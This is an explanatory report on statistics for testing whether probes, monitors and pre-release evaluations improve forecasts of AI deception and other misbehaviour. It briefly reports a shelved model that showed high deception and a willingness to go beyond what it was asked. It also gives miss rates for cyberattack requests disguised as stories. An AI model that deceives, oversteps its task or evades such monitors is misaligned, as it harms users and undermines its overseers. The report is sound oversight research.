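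However, a partial correlation can make a signal look more useful than it is when the baseline is strong. If the baseline already has an R² of 0.90, a signal with a partial correlation of 0.50 explains a quarter (0.50²) of the remaining 0.10 of variance, so R² rises by only 0.025.

### AUROC and log loss for yes-or-no outcomes

Many outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a conversation contains deception. For these, the team follows the same procedure but fits the two equations by logistic regression, which predicts a probability, and needs a different measure of accuracy.

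The usual measure of how much a signal adds is the change in AUROC, the share of pairs of one bad and one harmless case that the scores rank correctly. AUROC changes very little once the baseline is good. Suppose a probe's readings average half a standard deviation higher on deceptive conversations than on honest ones, follow a bell curve in each group and are unrelated to the baseline within each group. Adding the probe to a baseline that is no better than guessing raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64. Adding it to a baseline that separates the groups by two standard deviations raises AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.928. But in both cases, a probe reading one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of deception by about 1.65.

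Adding the probe to the strong baseline raises AUROC by only 0.006, partly because a good baseline leaves few pairs in the wrong order. AUROC also averages over all pairs, including many that don't affect any decision. If the team can tolerate flagging 1% of honest conversations, the strong baseline in this example catches 37% of the deceptive ones, and adding the probe raises that to 40%. That gain may be worth having, but a team that looks only at AUROC could easily overlook it.

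AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecast's probabilities were all small, doubling them would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but it would double the estimate of how many users a model will deceive.

Log loss avoids both problems. The loss for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a conversation turns out to be deceptive, a forecast that gave deception a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, and one that gave it 20% has a loss of 1.61. The unit is the nat, and a lower average is better. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecast gets its best expected score when its probabilities are the true ones.

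The drop in log loss can also be tested for significance. When the fitting data are reused for the test, the likelihood-ratio test doubles the total drop from the baseline equation to the combined one and compares it with a chi-square distribution. For one added signal, a total drop of 1.92 nats is significant at the 5% level. Cook recommends this as the first test of any new marker, partly because Demler and colleagues showed that the usual significance tests for a difference in AUROC are invalid when one model contains the other and the added marker is useless, which is the possibility the team wants to rule out.

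The likelihood-ratio test and AUROC can give very different impressions of how much a signal adds. *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture* (2026) tested whether the difference between two bone-density scores adds to a model that already had one of them and 12 other variables. The likelihood-ratio test gave p < 0.001, while AUROC rose by only 0.005 to 0.009. These results are compatible because a small p-value is evidence that the signal adds something but a poor measure of how much. To judge the size of the contribution, a team should look at the drop in log loss on test data and at how many more cases it would catch at its own threshold.

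### Counts of rare events

Forecasts of how often a misbehavior will occur need a score that works with very small counts. The ratio of the predicted rate to the observed one is a natural measure, but it is infinite or undefined when no cases turn up. Williams and colleagues therefore added half an event to each count and one to each sample size before calculating ratios. However, in a sample of 10,000 turns, observing one event instead of none then triples the smoothed rate, even though the difference may well be luck.

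For their main hypothesis tests they instead used a binomial likelihood, which is log loss applied to counts. It measures how probable the observed number of bad turns would be if the forecast rate were correct. Suppose one forecast is 10 bad turns per 100,000 and another is 20. If 100,000 turns include 12 bad ones, that count is 5.4 times as probable under the lower forecast as under the higher one. If 10,000 turns include 1 bad one, the count is only 1.4 times as probable under the lower forecast. The score therefore gives little weight to evidence from a few events, and it handles a count of zero without adjustment.

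However, common behaviors can dominate an average of these scores. Forecasting half the true rate worsens the score by about 19 nats for a behavior that occurs 100 times in the sample, but by less than 1 nat for one that occurs 4 times. A signal could improve forecasts of a rare but serious behavior yet barely change the average, so teams should also report each category's score.

### The dispute over reclassification indices

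Medical researchers have argued for years about how to measure the value of a new marker when AUROC hardly moves. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The net reclassification improvement, or NRI, sorts cases into risk categories and counts how many change category when the marker joins the model:

NRI = (share of bad cases moved up − share moved down) + (share of harmless cases moved down − share moved up)

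A "continuous" version counts any increase or decrease in predicted risk, however small. Their other index, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), measures how much the marker widens the gap in average predicted risk between bad and harmless cases.

The NRI spread quickly. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) attributes this to the belief that AUROC changes little even for valuable markers, and describes the NRI as "debunked". *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (2015) recounts some of the statistical criticism. Pepe and colleagues pointed out that no valid methods existed for testing whether an NRI differs from zero, and Kerr and colleagues questioned the proposed test and its variance formula.

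Hilden and Gerds raised a more basic objection, that poor calibration can increase the NRI. A useless marker can then pass the test far more often than the stated error rate. Cook reports that Hilden showed neither index is a proper scoring rule.

The IDI can improve even when a forecast gets worse. Suppose a forecast gives half of all conversations a 60% risk and the other half a 40% risk, and both figures are correct. The average predicted risk is 52% for the bad cases and 48% for the harmless ones, a gap of 4 points. Now exaggerate the forecasts to 90% and 10% without adding any information. The gap widens to 16 points, so the IDI shows an improvement of 0.12. Log loss rises from 0.67 to 0.98 nats, correctly showing that the forecast got worse.

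The NRI also gives the bad and harmless groups equal weight, which is a serious drawback when bad cases are rare. Suppose 40 of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a new signal leads a monitor to flag 4 more of them along with 1,000 more honest ones. The NRI is about +0.09 (0.10 − 0.01). Few teams would call that an improvement without first weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, as the net benefit measure does.

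Cook is less dismissive of the NRI than its harshest critics. The NRI can indicate whether a marker would change what doctors do if the risk categories are fixed in advance and tied to real decisions, and if researchers report its two halves separately. This use is reasonable, but a table of how many cases cross the threshold in each direction would work just as well.

Researchers still report the NRI and IDI. *Association Between Lipid Accumulation Product and Visceral Adiposity Index* (2026) tested whether two measures of abdominal fat improve a model of who has had a stroke. Adding one of them raised AUROC from 0.801 to 0.802 and gave an IDI of 0.001, but its continuous NRI was 0.211 (p < 0.001). The study sensibly concluded that there was no material improvement, though a reader who saw only the NRI would probably have concluded that there was. For an AI signal, a positive NRI should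 not count as evidence of added value unless log loss also improves on test data.

### An upper limit from information theory

All of these methods measure what a signal added in a particular equation. There is also a limit on what it could add in any equation, however clever. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a test of interpretability tools, prove such a limit for yes-or-no outcomes:

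gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Accuracy here is the share of cases that the best possible predictor gets right. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the outcome the signal adds to the baseline. It equals the drop in expected log loss when the best possible forecast uses the signal as well as the baseline. If I is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the signal has no predictive value beyond the baseline.

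The proof has three steps. The best predictor always guesses the more probable answer, so its accuracy can't rise by more than the average amount by which the signal shifts the predicted probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds each shift by the square root of half the information the signal provides in that case. The average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the overall gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the average information.

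How close a signal can come to the limit depends on the baseline. If the baseline puts every case at 50%, and the signal moves half of them to 60% and half to 40%, accuracy rises by 10 points, which is almost exactly the limit for the 0.0201 nats of information the signal adds. If the baseline already puts every case at 90%, a signal that moves them to 95% or 85% adds information but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the best guess for each case stays the same.

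The limit is too loose to be very useful for rare behaviors. If 40 in 100,000 conversations are deceptive, a signal that identified every one would provide about 0.0035 nats of information, and the formula would limit the accuracy gain to 4.2 percentage points. The real maximum is 0.04 points, since always answering "honest" is already 99.96% accurate.

The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A human auditor or a language model may use the baseline badly, and a new tool can then improve their predictions by more than the limit, for example by drawing attention to something already in the transcript. Similarly, a team can't calculate the limit just by plugging in its measured drop in log loss, because its baseline equation may not have used all the predictive information in the baseline.

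## Errors that create or hide a gain

A team can do this arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer if the numbers they start with are misleading. Errors in those numbers can make a useless signal look valuable or hide the value of a good one.

### Noise in the baseline

Controlling for a baseline removes only what the baseline measures. Suppose a team wants to control for general capability but has just one short test of it. The test's errors leave some differences in capability uncontrolled, and any signal that also reflects capability can predict the outcome by picking up those differences.

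Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how a noisy control variable can make a signal appear to add predictive value. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people die in swimming pools, so ice cream sales predict pool deaths, but they should add nothing once temperature is controlled for. In simulated data for 120 days, sales correlated 0.49 with deaths, and −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. When people's ratings of how hot it felt were used as the control instead, the partial correlation was 0.33. These ratings had a reliability of 0.40, which means that real differences in temperature accounted for only 40% of their variation and the rest was noise. The false relationship appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

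A significance test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of studies when the signal adds nothing. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the actual share for several typical situations, assuming that the signal and the baseline are equally reliable:

| Cases | Correlation of the baseline trait with the signal and with the outcome | False positives at reliability 0.40 | False positives at reliability 0.80 |
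|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Unlike most statistical problems, this one gets worse as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the relationship that the noisy control failed to remove. A probe study with thousands of transcripts is much more likely to make this error than a study of 30 models, which is fairly safe only because it can detect so little.

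The error is most common when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. It is less common when measures are very noisy, because they correlate weakly with everything, or very precise, because the statistical control then works. Reporting the size of the effect instead of its significance doesn't prevent the error. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 100 observations, reliabilities of 0.40 and a strong overlap, a signal with a true partial correlation of 0.01 had an average estimate of 0.22.

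Noise in the outcome is less dangerous because it lowers every correlation, which hides gains. If the outcome has a reliability of 0.70, every R² shrinks by 30%, so a gain of 0.094 becomes 0.066.

### Running the old test twice

Suppose a trait, such as a general tendency to deceive, correlates 0.50 with the outcome. A team's baseline test measures this trait with a reliability of 0.70, and a new signal measures only that trait, with the same reliability. Each then correlates 0.42 with the outcome (0.50 × √0.70), and they correlate 0.70 with each other. The baseline alone has an R² of 0.175, and adding the signal raises it to 0.206.

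The team would have got the same 0.206 by running the old test a second time. The gain is real, and a team that only wants a better forecast can use it. But it isn't evidence that the signal measures anything new, even though it would almost certainly be statistically significant with 1,000 transcripts.

The simplest check is the comparison with a second run described earlier, preferably with fresh items. If a second run isn't possible, the team can correct the partial correlation for the baseline's reliability, α:

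corrected partial = (α·r2 − r1·r12) / √((α − r12²)(α − r1²))

The three correlations are the same as in the earlier formulas, and setting α to 1 gives the ordinary partial correlation. In the repeated-test example, the corrected value is exactly zero.

The corrected value is zero when the baseline's reliability, α, equals r1·r12/r2. At that reliability, noise in the baseline would explain the whole gain. The earlier probe correlated 0.40 with the outcome and 0.50 with the baseline, and the baseline correlated 0.50 with the outcome. The ratio is therefore 0.625, and many short tests are no more reliable than that. If the probe had correlated only 0.20 with the baseline, the ratio would be 0.25, and noise would be a much less likely explanation.

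Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate both the noise in each measure and the relationships between the underlying traits. They reanalyzed data on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Psychologists believe three of the traits, including extraversion, are essentially the same in both. Ordinary regression made the two versions of a trait look like separate predictors of many of the 60 kinds of behavior in the data, while the structural models almost never did.

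A team with a single score per trait can't estimate the noise, but it can try a range of assumed reliabilities. When Westfall and Yarkoni did this for predictions of illegal drug use, the agreeableness scores from two questionnaires both contributed to the prediction only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the actual reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

These corrections need a lot of data. If the signal overlaps strongly with the baseline, detecting a partial correlation of 0.20 with 80% power takes about 200 cases when the baseline is noise-free, 400 when its reliability is 0.80, and 2,300 when its reliability is 0.40. Few studies will ever have that many models. But AI researchers can give a model many tests without the fatigue that limits psychologists' testing of people. Averaging six parallel versions of a test raises its reliability from 0.40 to 0.80. Repeating the same questions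 is less effective because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions.

A related mistake is to enter an old and a new measure of the same trait together, find that only the new one is significant, and conclude that the new one is better. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that when the two are equally good, this reasoning can lead to a false conclusion in 50% to 65% of studies at the worst sample sizes. The right method is to test directly whether the two contributions differ.

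### Too few models

With few models, chance alone can produce a large correlation. If the true correlation is zero and the study has n models, 95% of the results will fall within about:

± tanh(1.96 / √(n − 3))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard calculator function. With 7 models the range is ±0.75, and with 18 it is ±0.47. Narrowing it to ±0.20 takes about 97 models. Controlling for a baseline measure widens the range as much as removing one model would, so a partial correlation from 7 models that controls for one measure has a range of ±0.81. A large correlation in a small panel can therefore easily disappear in a larger one, as happened to a correlation described in a later section.

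Small panels also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 20 models and a baseline R² of 0.25, a gain has to be at least about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. If a signal's true gain is 0.03, any study of that size with a significant result will overstate the gain about fivefold or more. If only the significant studies get published, the literature will make the signal look far better than it is.

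The effective number of models is usually smaller than the number in the table. Models from one developer tend to share training data, methods and safety policies, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than one from a new developer. Suppose a study has 18 models, three from each of six developers, and models from the same developer correlate 0.7 with each other on both the signal and the outcome. The 18 models contain about as much information as 9 independent ones, and the range of observed correlations consistent with a true correlation of zero widens from ±0.47 to about ±0.66.

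The team can account for this by resampling whole developers. It draws developers at random, with replacement, includes all of each one's models, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only six developers, this interval will probably still be too narrow, so the team should also leave out one developer at a time to see whether the gain depends on any one of them.

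Larger samples of other units have the same problem. Williams and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs, but those pairs come from only three OpenAI releases. The correlation is decent evidence about OpenAI's models in that period and weak evidence about other developers' models.

### Range restriction

A correlation gets weaker when the cases differ less. Employers know this problem well, because they learn how well people do the job only for those they hired, and these are mostly people with high test scores. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction for selection on the signal itself:

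r_full = (S/s)·r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases, s is the standard deviation of the signal among them, and S is its standard deviation among all candidates. Suppose a deception test correlates 0.50 with deception across all the models a developer trains. The developer releases only those with acceptable scores, which shrinks the standard deviation of scores to 60% of its original value. Among the released models, the correlation is 0.33. Putting 0.33 into the formula, with S/s = 1/0.6, recovers the original 0.50. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that outcomes scatter equally around that line at every score.

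Safety evaluations have this problem whenever they influence releases. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns from internal testing. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do. Because the model was not released, nobody will observe how often it would have deceived ChatGPT users. If the tests were right about this model, the data are missing the case that would have supported them most strongly. Records of internal use may also be missing for such models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block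 a model before staff start using it.

Developers rarely select models on only one score. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants with two unrelated scores and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. Among those admitted, the two scores correlated −0.71, because anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. One test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. If a developer accepts somewhat worse safety results from a more capable model, capability and safety will likewise be negatively correlated among its released models, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

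Selection can also create an apparent gain. Release decisions usually depend on the tests a developer already has, so selection narrows the range of baseline scores more than the range of a new signal. The earlier probe correlated 0.20 with the baseline and added 0.094 to its R² of 0.25. If those figures hold among all candidates, and the developer selects on the baseline until its standard deviation shrinks to 60% of its original value, the baseline's R² among released models falls to 0.107 and the probe's gain rises to 0.112. The probe then appears to contribute about as much as the existing tests.

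A team can correct for selection on several scores at once, as the medical admissions study *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* did. But every correction requires the spread of scores among all candidates, which is often unknown. This is one reason psychologists still argue about such corrections. Developers could avoid this difficulty by recording the signal and the baseline for every model they consider, including those they shelve.

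With such records, a team can also treat the outcomes of shelved models as missing data and fill them in many times with plausible values. Pfaffel and colleagues found this more accurate than the standard formulas for yes-or-no outcomes. The method works only if the recorded scores explain why a model was shelved. If staff shelved a model because of a worry that no score captured, the filled-in values will be biased. The method also can't give a precise answer with only a handful of shelved models.

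The best remedy is to observe the rejected cases anyway. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study in which learner drivers who had failed the theory test were allowed to take the practical test, so that researchers could see how well theory scores predicted practical results. Releasing a deceptive model for research would be hard to justify, but a developer could have the shelved model answer a sample of past user conversations and count the bad replies, without showing them to any user. This is an imperfect substitute for deployment, but much better than no outcome data at all.

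### Mitigations that prevent the outcome

Developers can hide a test's predictive value by acting on its results. Suppose four models would deceive users in 20, 40, 80 and 160 of every 100,000 conversations, and a test ranks them perfectly. The developer retrains the two with the worst scores, which cuts their rates by 90%, to 8 and 16. If a team then compares the original scores with the rates after release, the rank correlation is −0.6 instead of 1. A team that looked only at the deployment data, without accounting for the retraining, would wrongly conclude that the test predicted worse than chance.

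Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model after internal evaluations, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. If such actions turn out to be rare, the rate alone won't be enough to tell whether the protections worked or the evaluations overstated the danger.

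To keep the comparison fair, the team should record every mitigation, its date and the score that prompted it. If the developer retrains the model, the team should run the test again and use the new score for the forecast. If the developer adds a filter or monitor around the model, attempted harms are a better outcome to measure than completed ones. For example, a developer that monitors a model's tool use could count the harmful actions the model tried to take, including those the monitor stopped. Users may give up and make fewer attempts once they meet a filter, so this count only estimates what would have happened without the filter.

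### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases is used to fit the signal or the equations, so the test set no longer works as a check. This differs from criterion contamination, where the signal and the outcome would overlap even in entirely new data.

Suppose a team has 2,000 transcripts from 50 scenarios and randomly assigns them to the fitting and test sets. Nearly every scenario will appear in both. A probe can then learn to recognize the scenarios and reproduce how often each one led to deception, so it will score well on the test set without detecting deception. Keeping all transcripts from a scenario in the same set removes this advantage, and a large drop in accuracy after that change is the clearest sign of leakage.

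How to split the data depends on the claim. A team that wants to forecast a new developer's models should hold out whole developers, and one that wants to forecast future releases should fit only on earlier ones. Williams and colleagues took the second approach for one of their baselines, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. They converted its scores into deployment rates for GPT-5.4 using only data from the three preceding models.

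Smaller steps can also leak information from the test set, such as standardizing the probe's readings using all the data or removing outliers after looking at their outcomes. The team should choose the scaling and the outlier rule using only the fitting set, then apply both unchanged to the test set.

### Picking the best version afterwards

A probe can read any of a model's layers, and a judge can use any number of prompts. A team that tries many versions and reports the best one will usually find an apparent gain, even if none of them adds predictive value.

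Suppose a team tries 40 useless signals on 20 models. If the signals are unrelated to each other, there is an 87% chance that at least one correlates significantly with the outcome, and the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.5, positive or negative. Probes on neighboring layers give similar readings, so picking the best of 40 layers exaggerates the correlation less than picking the best of 40 unrelated signals, but it still exaggerates it.

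The team should choose the layer or prompt using only the fitting set. If it holds out one model at a time for testing, it has to repeat the choice each time without that model, or the held-out model's data will influence the choice. It should also report how many versions it tried and give the baseline a similar number of attempts, as well as similar labels and computing time.

### Fixing the study in advance

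Preregistration means publishing dated hypotheses, predictions and analysis plans before seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and a second set, made with the changed method, on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

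After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts rates and miscopied the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting each mistake made a baseline stronger.

In the comparison with Challenging Prompts, the p-value was 0.135 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the last result should not count as confirmatory, because they already knew the outcomes. In the comparison with the previous model's rates, the second forecasts had a small average advantage (p = 0.20), but correcting a single wrong number in the baseline turned it into a small disadvantage (p = 0.66). Readers can see these changes only because the earlier versions are on record.

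A short protocol guards against most of these errors:

1. Name the outcome, the unit and the baseline, and check every baseline number against its source. If the claim is that the signal measures something new, plan a second run of the baseline test for comparison.
2. State the smallest gain that would change a decision, on the score that the study will use.
3. Calculate the sample size this requires. With a baseline R² of 0.25, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 takes about 58 independent models, and a gain of 0.05 takes about 117. With 20 models, the gain would have to be about 0.27. If there are too few models, choose a smaller unit, such as transcripts, and limit the claim to it, or call the study exploratory.
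4. Freeze the signal, including its layer, prompt and threshold, along with both equations and all the predictions. Register them before anyone looks at the outcomes.
5. Report the gain with its interval, and list the models withheld from release and the mitigations added since the forecast. Conclude that the signal adds too little only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain of interest. If anything changed after registration, give the results both with and without the change.

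## Deciding whether the gain is worth the cost

A better forecast has practical value only if someone would act differently because of it. Suppose a developer will release its new model unless it expects more than 100 deceptive conversations per 100,000. The baseline forecast is 40. Adding a probe changes it to 48, which turns out to be closer to the true rate, but the developer releases the model either way. If the developer's limit had been 45, the same correction would have stopped the release. To judge whether a signal is worth its cost, a team needs to know which decisions depend on the forecast and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

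### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables for employers considering a hiring test. The tables give the share of hires expected to do the job well, based on the test's validity, the base rate (the share of applicants who would do the job well) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired). The textbook chapter *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* expresses the share of hires who do well as true positives divided by all positives.

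The figures below come from the same model, in which test scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The last row applies the model to a monitor that flags 1% of transcripts when 0.1% are bad, and its result is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad.

| Base rate | Share selected | Result at validity 0.50 | Result at validity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 54% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 70% |
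| 50% | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

An employer that hires nine in ten applicants gains almost nothing from a more valid hiring test, because it rejects so few people. Similarly, a developer that releases nearly every model it trains gains little from a better pre-release evaluation, unless that evaluation would lead it to hold back more models.

In the last row, the more valid monitor catches 35 of every 100 bad transcripts instead of 23, a large improvement, but more than 96% of its flags are still false alarms. Whether the monitor is worth running depends on how much trouble the false alarms cause, which the tables don't measure. The tables also treat a barely adequate worker and an outstanding one as equally good.

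### Putting a value on each selection

Brogden addressed the second problem in 1949 with a formula for the value of a test in money, and Cronbach and Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965. To compare a new hiring procedure with the current one, an employer calculates:

gain = N × T × SD × (r_new − r_old) × z − extra cost

N is the number of people hired, T is how many years they stay, and SD is the standard deviation of the yearly value of their work. The two r's are the validities of the new and old procedures, and z is the average standardized test score of those hired, which is 1.40 if the employer hires the top 20%. If the new test supplements the old one, r_new should be the validity of the two combined.

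*Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for these calculations, works through an example of a test with a validity of 0.35, used to make 100 hires who stay three years, with an SD of $50,000 and costs of $75,000. Compared with hiring at random, the test is worth about $7.3 million. Compared with an existing procedure whose validity is 0.20, it is worth about $3.1 million, or 58% less. Few employers hire at random, so the first figure is of little use to most of them.

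The SD is the hardest input to estimate. *Utility Analysis* (Cabrera and Raju, 2001) describes a 1979 method in which supervisors estimate what an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles is worth. Supervisors often give very different figures for the same percentile. A simpler rule sets the SD at 40% of the average salary, but the percentile method tends to give values about 1.8 times as large. Any percentage error in the SD produces the same percentage error in the estimated gain before costs.

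The basic formula also leaves out taxes, the added expenses of higher output, and the lower present value of future money. The software guide's version includes these, and under it the test is worth about $580,000 over four years, compared with $3.1 million over three years under the basic formula.

Managers have not been very receptive to such estimates. Latham and Whyte found in 1994 that managers were less likely to support a new selection procedure after seeing its estimated value in money. The result held in a second study, in which an expert, Cronshaw, explained the method. Cronshaw later suggested that managers had taken the explanation for a sales pitch. Other researchers failed to reproduce the negative reaction, but according to Cabrera and Raju, none found strong support for the estimates either.

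For AI safety, the formula usefully shows that the same gain in validity is worth more when it affects many decisions and when the cases differ greatly in how much harm they do. Its units are harder to apply. Employers can start from salaries, but nobody has a comparable figure for one fewer deceived user. A team can more easily judge how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more bad case.

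### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin built a method on this kind of judgment in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which deals with medical predictions. The method starts from a threshold, t, the lowest risk at which one would act. Acting may mean taking a biopsy in medicine or, for an AI monitor, sending a transcript to a human reviewer.

The threshold implies a ratio of harms. Let B be the benefit of acting on a bad case and H the harm of acting on a harmless one. At a risk of exactly t, acting and not acting are equally good, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, and H/B = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 5%, this ratio is 1/19, so catching one bad case is worth 19 false alarms. The net benefit of a set of flags is:

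net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, flagged or not. Suppose a team monitors 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and sets its cut-off to flag 1% of the harmless ones. The baseline catches 60 of the bad transcripts, and the baseline plus a new signal catches 70.

| Strategy | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 10% |
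|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 60 | 999 | 0.00007 | −0.00051 |
| Baseline plus signal | 70 | 999 | 0.00017 | −0.00041 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 99,900 | −0.05158 | −0.11000 |

At a threshold of 5%, the signal more than doubles the monitor's net benefit, from the equivalent of catching 7 bad transcripts with no false alarms to the equivalent of catching 17. At a threshold of 10%, the signal adds the same 0.0001 to net benefit, but the monitor isn't worth using because it does worse than flagging nothing, with or without the signal.

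A set of flags is better than flagging nothing only when the share of flags that are correct is higher than the team's threshold, t. That share is 5.7% for the baseline and 6.5% with the signal, so if t is 6%, the monitor is worth running only with the signal.

The negative values at 10% show that a 1% false positive rate is too high for a team with that threshold, but the signal may still be useful to that team at a stricter cut-off. In a full decision curve analysis, the cut-off moves with t, because the forecast flags only cases whose predicted risk is at least t. If a stricter cut-off reduced false alarms to 100 and still caught 30 bad transcripts, the net benefit at 10% would be 0.00019.

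The team should choose the threshold, t, before looking at the results. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes the common mistake of finding the thresholds where a model does best and then recommending those thresholds to users. If people reasonably disagree about t, the team can calculate net benefit over the whole range they would accept. If using the signal gives a higher net benefit than the alternatives throughout that range, it is worth using, costs aside, and the team doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

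Unlike the reclassification indices, net benefit is a proper scoring rule, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out. It is also practical for monitoring because it doesn't require the number of bad transcripts the team failed to flag, which the team doesn't know. Reviewers can count the true and false positives by reading the flagged transcripts.

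### How many cases to test for one more catch

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of running the signal. To include it, a team can take the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit, which gives the number of cases it has to test for each additional true positive. Medical researchers call this number the test trade-off. In the example, the gain is 0.0001, so the team has to run the signal on 10,000 transcripts to catch one more bad one. That additional catch costs $1 if the signal costs a hundredth of a cent per transcript, and $100 if it costs a cent.

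Setup costs come on top of this. Suppose installing the signal takes $50,000 of engineering time. A product with 10 million transcripts a year would get 1,000 additional catches in the first year, at a setup cost of $50 each, while one with 100,000 transcripts would get 10, at $5,000 each.

Vickers and colleagues also describe a way to account for the burden of testing in the net benefit. The team decides how many cases it would be willing to test to find one bad case if the signal were perfect, then subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. A team willing to test 20,000 transcripts would subtract 0.00005 and keep half of the gain. A team willing to test only 5,000 would subtract 0.0002, which is more than the gain, so it should not use the signal.

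Such calculations can show that a clearly valid signal is not worth adding. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* compares an 18-gene urine test with a 7-gene version. At least 122 or 229 patients, depending on which other information the tests included, would need the larger test for each additional true positive. The study concludes that the larger test is not worthwhile in practice. For comparison, *Urine NGAL as a biomarker for septic AKI* reports that when a urine marker is added to a clinical model for kidney injury, 40 patients must be tested for each additional true positive.

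The trade-off is very uncertain when the gain is small. In the prostate study, different ways of cleaning the data moved the higher figure from 126 to 1,369. In the transcript example, if the signal found 15 bad transcripts that the baseline missed and missed 5 that the baseline caught, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1.5 to 18.5 catches. The trade-off could be anywhere from 5,400 to 68,000 transcripts.

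Overfitting makes the trade-off look too favorable, because net benefit, like R², comes out too high on the data used for fitting. In the simulations in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), repeated 10-fold cross-validation corrected this best. This method splits the data randomly into tenths, predicts each tenth with equations fitted on the other nine, and averages the results over many such splits.

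### Using the costly signal only on doubtful cases

A team can often keep most of a costly signal's benefit by running a cheap signal on every case and the costly one only where it could move the estimated risk across the decision threshold. The risk estimates for these cases usually aren't centered on 50%.

Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the costly signal can at most multiply the odds that a transcript is bad by 50 or divide them by 10. Whatever the signal shows, a transcript with a risk below about 0.1% will stay under the threshold, and one with a risk above about 34% will stay over it. The signal can change the decision only for transcripts between these two values, so the team doesn't need to pay for it on the rest.

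*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper from January 2026, tested this arrangement on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models prompted to classify the same requests. Their main measure was an error rate that weighted the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and gave little weight to false positives on harmless security questions.

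That weighting still treats a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, because it applies to rates and attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 requests is an attack, a tenfold weight on the false positive rate makes one missed attack about as bad as 100 false alarms. This corresponds to flagging requests when the predicted probability of an attack is above about 1%.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
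|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13% | 34% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55% | 42% |
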